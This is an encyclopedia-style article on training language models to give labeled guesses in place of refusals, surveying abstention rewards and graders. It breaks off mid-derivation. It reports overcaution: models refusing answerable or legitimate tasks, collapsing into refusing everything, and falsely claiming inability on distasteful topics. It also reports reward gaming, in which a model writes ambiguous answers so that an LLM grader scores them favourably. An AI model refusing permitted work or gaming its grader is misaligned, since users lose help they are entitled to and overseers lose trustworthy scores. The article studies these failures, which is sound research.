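# Comply-and-label training: teaching language models to give labeled guesses instead of refusing

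## Refusing for fear of fabricating, and the proposed correction

Comply-and-label training is a proposed remedy for unnecessary refusals that honesty training can cause in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write by predicting likely continuations of a text, and a likely continuation can be false. Researchers call false output that reads as fact "hallucination". Developers have countered it partly by training models to decline when they lack the answer. This helps, but a model may also refuse a legitimate task because the result would contain invented or approximate content, even when the user wanted an approximation. This is called fabrication-averse refusal. Comply-and-label training would use examples and rewards to teach the model to do such tasks and say plainly which parts are guesses.

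Language models can decline many questions they could answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how users respond to refusals, cites a result from the HalluLens benchmark. In one factual task, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted, but it also had a false refusal rate of 56.77%, meaning it declined that share of the answerable questions. Because this figure comes from an old model and from questions with known answers, it is weak evidence of how often current models refuse to reconstruct or estimate something.

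### A lost email and five notes

Take a hypothetical user whose mail archive has failed. She wants back an email about an event she is organizing, and she has five notes on it:

- It came from Dana, the caterer, in early March.
- The venue had moved from the library to the town hall.
- A deposit of £400 fell due that Friday.
- Dana wanted a final headcount.
- The tone was apologetic.

She asks a model to reconstruct the email. It could reply in at least four ways.

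| Response type | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Fabrication-averse refusal | "I don't have the original email, so anything I wrote would be an invention. I can't help with this." |
| Vague hedge | A full email, under the line "Please note that this may contain inaccuracies." |
| Unlabeled fabrication | A full email, under the line "Here is what Dana sent you." It blames the change of venue on a burst pipe. |
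| Labeled guess | The same full email, with a note: "The sender, date, venue, deposit, headcount and apologetic tone come from your notes. The wording and the burst pipe are my guesses." |

If the model invents the burst pipe without labeling it, the user may repeat it to the library. A vague hedge is a general caution that doesn't tell her which content is uncertain or why, so she would have as much reason to doubt the deposit as the pipe. With the labeled guess, she can strike out the pipe and keep the rest. The refusal avoids inventing a pipe but leaves her without an email.

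Now suppose she asks, "What exactly did the email say?" Her first message was an approximation request, which a plausible reconstruction or estimate would satisfy. This one is a factual request, which only a true answer would satisfy, and no draft can supply Dana's exact words. The model should reply that the wording can't be recovered from these notes, and perhaps restate what the notes do establish. Refusing was a mistake for the first request but is close to correct for this one, even though the model has the same information.

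### Grounds for declining

"Refusal" covers declining for any reason. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides the refusals in public training datasets into two basic families: the model should not do the thing (for example, because it is illegal), or it cannot (for example, because it lacks the information). Abstention, in the narrow sense of declining because the model does not know, belongs to the second family. Some evidence suggests that the distinction exists inside models as well as in their wording. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the two types using matched prompts and finds features specific to each in a model's final layers, along with some structure that both share.

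Fabrication-averse refusal fits neither family neatly, because the model lacks knowledge but refuses on the moral ground that filling the gap would be dishonest. The nearest documented case is in *Artificial Organisations* (2026), a study of AI agents that check one another's work. One agent had to synthesize knowledge from a source that allowed only the extraction of metadata. Its first attempt invented thematic categories, which a checking agent flagged as fabricated. Among later attempts, the system's critic gave bare extraction 28 out of 100, an explicit refusal with four alternatives 85, and a further version that treated refusal as an institutional success 92. None of the scored attempts was a synthesis with its guesses labeled. The refusal was the right outcome for a reader who needed facts, but for one who wanted a rough draft it would have been the fault that comply-and-label training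 targets. *Artificial Organisations* does not claim that the pattern holds beyond its own setting.

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, give a formal account that helps to locate the error. For a prompt *x* and a candidate response *y*, they define three scores between 0 and 1: *a(x)*, how far the prompt is answerable; *c(x, y)*, the model's confidence in the response; and *h(x, y)*, how well prompt and response accord with human values. A refusal function *r(x, y)* combines them:

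- *r* = 1, full abstention, if any of the three scores is 0
- *r* = 0, a plain answer, if all three are 1
- *r* = *M(a, c, h)* otherwise, where the system's designer chooses *M*

In the lost-email example, the task doesn't conflict with human values and the five notes are enough to write from, so whether the model should abstain depends on *c*, its confidence that its response is correct. That confidence is close to 0 if a correct draft must match what Dana sent, in which case the model should abstain, but it is high if the draft must agree with the notes and read like a caterer's apology. A model that refuses for fear of fabricating seems to apply the first standard to a request that called for the second.

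Values of *r* between 0 and 1 represent what Wen and colleagues call partial abstention, where a response both answers and abstains. Their example is "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...", which they describe as self-contradictory. A good labeled guess also abstains in part, but it doesn't contradict itself, because it gives a plausible email without claiming to reproduce the exact words. They also note that some systems apply a threshold that turns partial abstention into full compliance or full refusal. Such a threshold would eliminate labeled guesses.

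A model can also give a broader answer instead of declining. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to do this when the finer details are uncertain. That suits a question about a birth date, where the right decade is still useful. It would help little with the lost email, since a broader version of the email is more or less the five notes.

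A model's statement that it cannot do something is also weak evidence that it can't. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* collects examples from Claude models several generations old. When asked whether it could draw a cat in text characters, Claude 3 Sonnet answered yes and drew one. When asked the same about a bomb, it denied being able to draw at all. About three quarters of the tested pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects split this way, and none split the opposite way. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no internet access, returned a list of repositories when asked to search GitHub for "delicious fish". When asked to search for "rotten fish", it replied that it could not search GitHub in real time.

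These examples concern distasteful subjects, and Anthropic picked them by hand and makes no claim about their frequency. They are still relevant to the lost email. A model that replies "I can't reconstruct it" may be able to write such an email easily. The reply about delicious fish avoided refusing but had a different fault, because it presented repositories as search results without labeling where they came from. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, reports that models' descriptions of their behavior often differ from what they do, so anyone counting refusals needs to check what the user received.

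### How the training would work

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on prompts paired with target responses. It adjusts the model's weights to make each piece of the target more probable, given the prompt and the pieces before it. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025), an entry in a contest that deducted a point for each wrong answer, shows the usual way to teach abstention. The team's target was the reference answer for questions its system could answer, and "I don't know" for the rest. Comply-and-label training would add a third target, a labeled reconstruction, for approximation requests. The choice of targets matters. Wen and colleagues cite two studies in which fine-tuning for abstention made models more conservative and increased incorrect refusals.

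In preference training, the trainer supplies a better and a worse response to the same prompt. A method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the better one more probable relative to the worse, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. The DB3 team ranked the correct answer above "I don't know" for answerable questions, and "I don't know" above a hallucinated answer for unanswerable ones. The lost email example would need two comparisons, one ranking the labeled guess above the refusal and one ranking it above the unlabeled fabrication. With only the first, the model might learn just to write an email instead of refusing, whether or not it labels the email as a guess. Wen and colleagues report that both research groups they cite on over-conservative fine-tuning used DPO to address the problem.

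In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, so no target text is needed. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scores several responses to the same prompt and favors those above the group's average. Suppose a labeled reconstruction earns 1, a refusal 0.3 and an unlabeled fabrication 0. If the model produces one labeled reconstruction, two refusals and one fabrication, the average is 0.4, so the labeled reconstruction becomes more probable and the other responses less probable. But if it produces three refusals and one fabrication, the average is 0.225 and the refusals become more probable. GRPO can strengthen only what the model already produces, which is a reason to fine-tune on labeled examples first. The reward for refusing also has to be set carefully. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026),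 a reward of just 0.05 for declining led one search agent to refuse 99.9% of the time.

All three methods can use contrastive training data, which consists of matched examples that differ in one feature and have different target responses, so that the model learns what the feature changes. The two lost-email requests make such a pair because the notes are the same but the request and the target response differ. A model trained only on the example where it writes up the notes is likely to do the same when the user asks for the exact words.

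Research on safety refusals suggests that a few training examples matched to what triggers refusals can work better than many generic ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares 248 harmless examples, built around the words and phrases that trigger refusals, with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general-purpose training set. The generic set consistently produced strong over-refusal, while the matched examples gave a much better balance of safety and usefulness. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes over-refusal to similar internal representations of toxic prompts and prompts that only look toxic, and reduces it by training the model to separate the two. It is less clear that these methods will work for fabrication. The model can learn from a word like "inject" because it appears in the prompt, but whether a user wants a draft or the truth often depends on a purpose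 the user never states.

### Two claims, and the nearest experiment

The case for comply-and-label training rests on two claims. The first is that it restores helpfulness by getting models to answer approximation requests with labeled guesses instead of refusals, and the second is that it does not increase unlabeled fabrication on factual requests. These claims need separate tests, because a model that answers every prompt would score well on a test that only counted refusals, and one that refuses every prompt would never fabricate. Stock cautions could distort both measurements, since a model that adds one to every answer no longer refuses, and a lenient grader might accept the caution as a label.

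No known published experiment trains and tests the whole recipe. The closest is *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of video models. Annotators wrote 1,721 questions about short silent clips and sorted the questions by how much the clip reveals. For some questions, the clip shows the answer. For others, it shows only a clue that narrows the answer, such as the neck of a stringed instrument at the edge of the frame. For the rest, nothing on screen helps, as when the answer is a product name too small to read.

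The researchers then fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in two runs on the same 546 new questions. The runs differed only in the targets for the 147 questions with partial evidence. One run used "Cannot be determined from the video." The other used the form "Probably X, because C", where C is the visible clue. A third run used the "Probably" targets and paired every question with two prompts, one that offered guessing as an option and one that only asked for a brief answer. The results below are percentages from tests with a prompt that allowed answers and refusals. Guessing was also an option, except in the refusal-trained model's training targets.

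| Version of the model | Partial evidence: correct labeled guess | Partial evidence: refusal | No evidence: answer stated as fact | No evidence: labeled guess | Full evidence: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.4 | 50.3 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.0 | 91.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| Trained to guess | 40.4 | 30.8 | 3.5 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| Trained to guess, two prompts | 50.2 | 17.5 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 1.1 |

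These results are encouraging for helpfulness. Changing 147 targets led a model that had almost never guessed to give a correct, labeled guess on two in five partial-evidence questions, without increasing refusals when the clip showed the answer. Examples in the prompt, without training, raised that rate only to 9.3%. The labels also reflected differences in accuracy, as 69.8% of the trained model's guesses were correct, compared with 89.5% of its definite answers. However, correct definite answers on full-evidence questions fell from 90.3% to 84.4%, mainly because the model now hedged on some of these questions.

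The measured effect of training to guess on fabrication depends on which model is used for comparison. Compared with the original model, it cut unsupported answers stated as fact from 12.5% to 3.5%. But comply-and-label training is meant for models that already refuse too much. The model trained to refuse better represents those, and it stated an unsupported answer as fact only 0.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained both versions from the same starting point, so they did not observe what happens when a refusing model learns to guess. Training also increased guessing where there was no basis for it. The version trained with two prompts refused 63.5% of questions about a completely black clip, down from 99.5% before training. When a question with no visible answer contained a wrong suggestion, the single-prompt version adopted the suggestion 39% of the time, up from 28%, though it usually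 labeled the answer as a guess.

The study does not test the hardest part of the recipe, which is handling requests that come with the same evidence but differ in what the user wants, like the two lost-email requests. Its questions differ instead in how much evidence the video holds. The study used only supervised fine-tuning, and it did not test whether a model that had learned to guess would start inventing names and dates when asked ordinary factual questions. Evidence on those matters has to come from experiments on single parts of the recipe. For example, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to emit a marker whenever its reasoning appeared unreliable.

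## Three-way rewards and the drift toward refusal

The reward for each kind of response in training partly determines whether a model guesses, refuses or labels its guess. In the usual scheme for factual questions, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance, so guessing has the higher expected reward however small the chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and most of the work below starts from it.

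In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with short answers. Correct answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, but abstentions fell from 6.0% to zero, so the model answered the other 43.7% of the questions incorrectly.

Instructions in the prompt don't easily undo this habit. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and allowed them to abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even when a wrong answer lost 100 points and a correct one earned 1. A 10% error rate under that scoring gives an average of about −9 points per question, whereas a model that never answered would score zero. Newer systems have since replaced tested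 models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, so current models may follow such instructions better.

### Putting a price on errors

The obvious repair is to make a wrong answer cost more than an admission of ignorance. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, use a three-way reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation and let the trainer choose the penalty, so that a wrong answer earns −*L*. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering beats abstaining when

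*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > 0, which means *p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

With *L* = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong, but with *L* = 10, only when it is at least 91% sure.

A trainer can also change the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) keeps +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones and varies the reward *r* for "I don't know", which puts the threshold at (1 + *r*) / 2. The Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest, giving an open admission of uncertainty the same reward as a correct answer.

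| Reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Jha and colleagues, *r* = 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 65% |
| Reinforced Hesitation, *L* = 10 | 1 | 0 | −10 | 91% |
| Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that comes with web pages to consult. With those pages, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without the pages, the same model's wrong answers, averaged over four benchmarks, fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Greater caution reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct answers more, from 22.7% to 18.6%. Wrong answers on CRAG also fell for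 a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, from 26.4% to 17.3%.

The TruthRL model seems to have abstained mostly where it should. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it declined 84.5% and got 15.5% wrong, while a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, and the model abstained more as the reward rose, as expected from the formula. It abstained on 15.4% of questions at a reward of −0.5, 24.0% at 0, and 33.7% at 0.5. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct answers by about 6.

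Supervised fine-tuning on "I don't know" targets, which the DB3 team used, is a cruder way to teach the same thing. One version, R-Tuning, can cause abstention far beyond the intended questions. After Wei and colleagues applied R-Tuning to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using CRAG, the model declined 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and solved only 2.4%, down from 83.0%. The TruthRL model solved 84.6%. Gao and colleagues report a similar failure: after R-Tuning on Natural Questions, the same Llama model declined 87.8% of a set of multiple-choice science questions. They argue that such fine-tuning makes models memorize refusal patterns, and that its labels become outdated because the questions a model can answer differ between models and change during training. GRAIT, a 2025 method, limits over-refusal by weighting training examples by their gradients (how each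 would change the model), but in Gao and colleagues' view it still depends on fixed labels for one particular model.

### How a three-way reward can teach a model to refuse everything

Reinforcement learning can also cause over-refusal. Suppose GRPO samples four responses to a question, of which three are wrong answers and one is "I don't know". Under TruthRL's reward they earn −1, −1, −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.75. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward, so the abstention gets +0.75 and each wrong answer gets −0.25. (It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the sizes but not the signs.) The update makes "I don't know" more probable and the three wrong answers less probable. The trainer wants this in this case, since the model showed no sign of knowing the answer.

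If one of the three wrong answers is right instead, the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and 0, and the mean is −0.25. The correct answer gets +1.25, but the abstention still gets +0.25. Wei and colleagues class any group with both a correct answer and an abstention as discouraging abstention. By this arithmetic, though, abstention scores below the mean only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. For a general penalty *L*, correct answers must outnumber wrong ones by more than *L* to 1. This is the same threshold, *L* / (1 + *L*), applied to the sampled answers.

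The drift toward refusal comes from the mix of groups early in training. A group affects how often the model abstains only if it contains at least one abstention and at least one other kind of response. Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from two models. Among the groups that met this condition, those with only wrong answers and abstentions dominated. Each such group makes "I don't know" more likely, as long as abstaining earns more than an error. Since all questions share one set of weights, the model also starts abstaining on questions it could have learned to answer. If every response in a group is an abstention, each earns 0 and the mean is 0, so no response is reinforced or discouraged. A model that abstains on everything therefore gets no signal to start answering again.

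Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". When they trained a model with the three-way reward in batches of 64 questions, it soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. With batches of 128 and 256, the model didn't collapse completely but still lost accuracy early on. Batch size can't be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues also used batches of 64 and their models kept answering. The two teams used different training questions, and Wei and colleagues let the model reason step by step before answering, while Gao and colleagues trained it to answer directly in at most 64 tokens. A model that starts out with fewer correct answers will produce more of the groups that reward abstaining.

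An unreliable grader can cause the same drift. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based check, wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but the reported scores imply that correct answers fell to about zero. This is probably because such checks reject correct answers in unexpected wording. The model then appears to be right much less often than it is, so refusing earns more reward on average than answering.

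KARL counters this drift by changing the reward and training in two stages. The trainer samples eight responses to each question and treats the question as solvable if any of them is correct. On solvable questions, correct answers earn +1, while errors and abstentions both earn −1. On the rest, abstentions earn +1 and errors earn −1. The first stage uses this reward on half of the data and a plain right-or-wrong reward on the other half. The plain reward gives 0 to every response in a group of only wrong answers and abstentions, so that group has no effect on training. This gives the model time to find correct answers before abstention takes over. The second stage uses the new reward on all the data to turn the remaining errors into abstentions.

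The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, in percent.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 |
| KARL, with only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage | 55.5 | 0.0 | 44.5 |

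The last row shows the opposite problem. The first stage removed abstention entirely, and the second could not restore it because the model never produced an "I don't know" to reward. Gao and colleagues saw something similar when they trained on easy questions, about 90% of which the model could already answer. After training, it abstained on 0.5% of questions and got 51.0% wrong. In comply-and-label training, a trainer might add many approximation requests that the model can always fulfill. Without enough hard factual questions as well, the model may have few chances to learn to decline.

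KARL improves on the three-way reward if the aim is fewer needless refusals. Compared with that reward, it recovered 7.8 points of correct answers but added 5.2 points of wrong ones. Its definition of a solvable question may be part of the reason. If the other seven responses are all attempts at an answer, KARL gives guessing a higher expected reward than refusing once the chance of being right passes about 20%, compared with 50% under TruthRL. So on a question that the model gets right one time in four, KARL favors a confident answer that will usually be wrong. A labeled guess would suit such a question better, but KARL has no reward for one.

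### Adjusting the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues tested how far a trainer can control abstention by changing only the penalty. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights & Knaves puzzles, in which each islander either always lies or always tells the truth and the solver has to work out which. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

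The run with a penalty of 10 nearly collapsed but recovered. Around step 80 the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it abstained on only 10% of them, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. A spike in refusals during training therefore isn't always permanent. As long as the model still attempts some answers and gets enough of them right, the reward can bring the refusal rate back down.

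On competition mathematics, with the larger Qwen3.5-4B, the tradeoff between wrong answers and refusals was milder. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and left 87.6% of answers correct, slightly below the 88.6% without a penalty. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers further, to 2.75%, but the model then declined about a third of the problems.

The model could answer many of the questions it had refused. When the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again, up to 64 times. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, with a much smaller rise in wrong answers.

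They also tried to train one model to handle all the penalties, sampling a penalty for each mathematics problem, stating it in the prompt and scoring the answer accordingly. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate moved by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points between models that each trained on a single penalty. Comply-and-label training similarly needs one model to be strict with factual requests and lenient with approximation requests. The wording of a request may be an easier cue to learn than a number, but this result makes it unsafe to assume that the model will learn to use it from the reward alone.

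Jha and colleagues adjusted the other side of the reward. They used medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know", and trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. Each cell shows the percentages of correct, wrong and "I don't know" responses.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
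| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The thresholds explain much of this. Before training, and without the extra option, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly. At a reward of 0, a model should answer only if it has a better than even chance of being right. Granite falls short of that on average, and it abstained on 78% of the questions. Qwen started at 67.5%, just above the 65% required at the highest setting, and it kept answering more than half the time. A reward that makes one model suitably careful can make a weaker one abstain on most questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points in this table mean little, but the jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be chance.

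Granite had the opposite problem on open-ended mathematics. It almost never said "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had nothing to strengthen, and the trained model still abstained on 0% of the problems. Fine-tuning it first on examples of "I don't know" made it abstain, but the rate was hard to control. When the examples covered the problems that Granite had got wrong, a reward of −0.5 for abstaining led to 44.4% abstention, and a reward of 0 led to 96.1%. The rate of labeled guesses might be equally hard to control if a model is fine-tuned on them before reinforcement learning.

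### Paying abstention as much as a correct answer

In theory, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward should teach a model to refuse every question faster than other rewards would. The trainer retrieves web pages relevant to a response, and another language model checks the response against them for contradictions. The response earns 1 if there are none and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always earns 1, the highest possible reward.

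Chen and colleagues nevertheless trained a model that still answered many questions. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, which asks about people and things that are often obscure, and on 27.5% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. Training preserved the model's knowledge. When Chen and colleagues made it answer every question, it scored 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, slightly better than before training.

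Those forced answers also show roughly how many correct answers the model lost by abstaining. When it was free to abstain, it answered about 18% of PopQA and 44% of GPQA correctly, about 3 and 5 percentage points less than when it had to answer. If its other answers stayed the same, it could have correctly answered about one in twenty of the PopQA questions it declined and one in six of the GPQA questions. For someone who needs facts, that is a modest loss compared with the errors avoided. Someone who wanted a best guess would lose more, since the model withheld a guess each time it abstained.

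Chen and colleagues credit the balance largely to a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that discourages the model from moving far from its original behavior. Since a correct answer and an abstention earn the same, the smallest change that earns full reward is to keep the correct answers and replace the wrong ones with abstentions. When the penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative responses instead. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if any general skill fell by more than 10%. Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty of similar strength and still saw collapse, so the penalty can't be the only safeguard. Chen and colleagues' reward may also help, because it raises correct answers and abstentions equally when a group contains both along with wrong answers. Their training prompts came from real chatbot conversations, and many called for more than a short fact.

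In longer texts, the reward mostly taught the model to leave things out. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 factual claims to 13.6 on average, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. These omissions help readers of a biography, but leaving things out would be wrong for the lost email, where the user wants the gaps filled.

### Filtering answers by confidence instead

Another approach has the model always answer and state its confidence, while a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. The trainer doesn't have to reward "I don't know", so the abstention trap can't arise, and an operator can change the threshold without retraining the model.

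Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with one trained to state its confidence, using *L* / (1 + *L*) as the cutoff. On competition mathematics, the two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher at every other penalty, and its advantage was clearest when the penalty was high. Wei and colleagues object to confidence training on more general grounds, arguing that even a perfectly calibrated model will hallucinate on questions beyond its knowledge if it always answers.

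That objection is strong if the user sees only the answer, but weaker if the user also sees the confidence, because a wrong answer marked as 20% likely is not presented as fact. A filter also suits comply-and-label training because the model still produces a guess when its confidence is too low to pass, whereas a model trained to write "I don't know" may not produce one. An operator could withhold the low-confidence guess from someone who made a factual request and show it, with a label, to someone who asked for an estimate.

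### How the graders treat a labeled guess

None of these rewards has a separate category for a labeled guess, so each grader has to treat it as an abstention or as an ordinary answer. Jha and colleagues' medical questions require a single letter, which leaves no room for a label. Reinforced Hesitation scores only a marked answer field, counting a solution as right or wrong and "I don't know" as an abstention. A caution outside the field doesn't affect the score, and one inside it could break the required format and be penalized. TruthRL's judge compares the answer with a reference and must reject self-contradictory answers, but it has no rule for hedged ones, so "Probably 1987" would most likely score the same as "1987".

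KARL's rule is the most explicit. A program searches each response for phrases such as "I don't know", counts any response that contains one as an abstention, and sends only the rest to a judge. When asked what would happen after farmers drove away the hawks that hunted their chickens, one model replied that the chicken population would likely increase but that it didn't know the exact outcome. This counted as an abstention even though it contained a guess. Under this rule, "I don't know, but probably 1987" earns no more than "I don't know", even if 1987 is right. If 1987 is wrong, "Probably 1987" is penalized as much as a flat assertion. The model gains nothing in either case by offering a labeled guess.

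Gao and colleagues had a good reason for being so strict. When they used a language model to sort responses into correct, wrong and abstaining, the trained model learned to write ambiguous answers. The grader could count these as correct if they contained the right answer and as uncertain if they didn't. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, an ambiguous answer earns *p* on average, a plain answer earns 2*p* − 1 and an abstention earns 0. The ambiguous answer is never worse than either, so the model can maximize its expected reward by hedging on every question, even when it knows the answer.

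Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward has a different gap, because its stated rule penalizes only claims that the retrieved pages contradict. No web page describes Dana's email, so a draft that blames a burst pipe would earn the full reward whether or not it labeled the pipe as a guess. When the pages do contradict a guess, the rule penalizes it with or without a label, though a lenient grader might accept the label as an admission of uncertainty.

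## Scoring rules that make a labeled guess worthwhile

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, has treated a hedged answer as a separate outcome since 2024. The first version (OpenAI, 2024) ranked the possible outcomes when a question may be beyond the model. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. "Hedged" is looser than "labeled", since the suggested wordings include "I think" and "It might be". The difference is small for a one-fact answer, because the hedge can only refer to that fact.

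OpenAI (2025) kept the ranking unchanged in the October 27, 2025 version, but either of two later revisions could have changed it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on August 18, 2026 removed outdated guidance for older models that didn't reason before answering, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. On October 29, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values and cut most of its detailed style guidance, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

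Under the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should still be transparent about what they know and don't know, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI told reporters that its current models don't yet fully behave as the document describes, so the Spec is evidence only of how OpenAI wants them to behave.

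### What the written rules imply for a reconstruction

The ranking alone doesn't determine whether a model should guess, because the guess could turn out to be right or wrong. The examples in the October 2025 version show how much depends on the question. In one, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin", a 32-character code that a computer derives from the word. OpenAI wants the model to express uncertainty and recommend a tool. Answering "I believe it's" followed by a wrong hash is a violation, although giving the same hash without the hedge is worse. This seems right, since a guessed hash has practically no chance of being correct and a nearly correct one is useless.

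OpenAI is more lenient on a difficult competition mathematics problem. It rates a flawed solution that names its doubtful assumption as having only "minor issues", and it gives the same rating to an admission of failure after two attempts. It rates "This question is too hard for me" as a violation. This places a hedged wrong answer above one kind of non-answer, contrary to OpenAI's own ranking, probably because a user can check the named assumption and continue from there. A good label also gives the user something to check, unlike a vague hedge.

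Requests for invented content fall under different guidance. When a user wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article, OpenAI expects the model to supply them, because the user has no reasonable expectation that they are true. The lost email is a harder case because the user expects the £400 deposit to be real and knows that some of the rest will be invented, but can't tell which parts. Here OpenAI's rule of thumb is to communicate uncertainty whenever that would, or should, influence what the user does. The burst pipe meets that test because she might mention it to the library. The model may put the qualifier next to the uncertain passage or at the end.

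OpenAI also wants models to attempt most unclear tasks and tell the user what further information would help. The exceptions are tasks that are too ambiguous and tasks where a wrong assumption would do too much harm. If someone asks for help with a Valentine's card for her husband and gives no details, the model should ask for some first, because a generic card wouldn't help her much. If someone shows it a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, both "It looks like ibuprofen" and "I can't answer that" are violations. The model should ask for the name of the medication. The lost email comes with five notes and carries little risk, so neither exception applies.

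*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Its honesty standards apply to sincere assertions, in which Claude puts something forward as true in its own voice, but they don't apply in the same way to performative assertions, which both sides understand are not Claude's own claims. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* (thezvi) gives playing devil's advocate and playing a character as examples of performative assertions.

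By that standard, writing "I'm so sorry, a pipe burst at the library" in Dana's voice is not a lie, because the user asked for a draft and knows that Claude is not Dana. "Here is what Dana sent you" is a sincere assertion, and it is false. The note that lists the guesses is also sincere, so it has to be accurate. But the distinction only works if both sides know which sentences are performance. Without a label, a user who has forgotten most of an email may think the model worked out the burst pipe from her notes. Both companies' rules therefore give a model a reason to label the pipe as a guess, but no grounds to refuse the reconstruction.

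### When a labeled guess pays

To train a model on such a ranking, a trainer has to turn it into numbers. Let the rewards be

- *a* for a right answer without a label
- *b* for a right answer with a label
- *r* for a refusal
- −*c* for a wrong answer with a label
- −*d* for a wrong answer without a label

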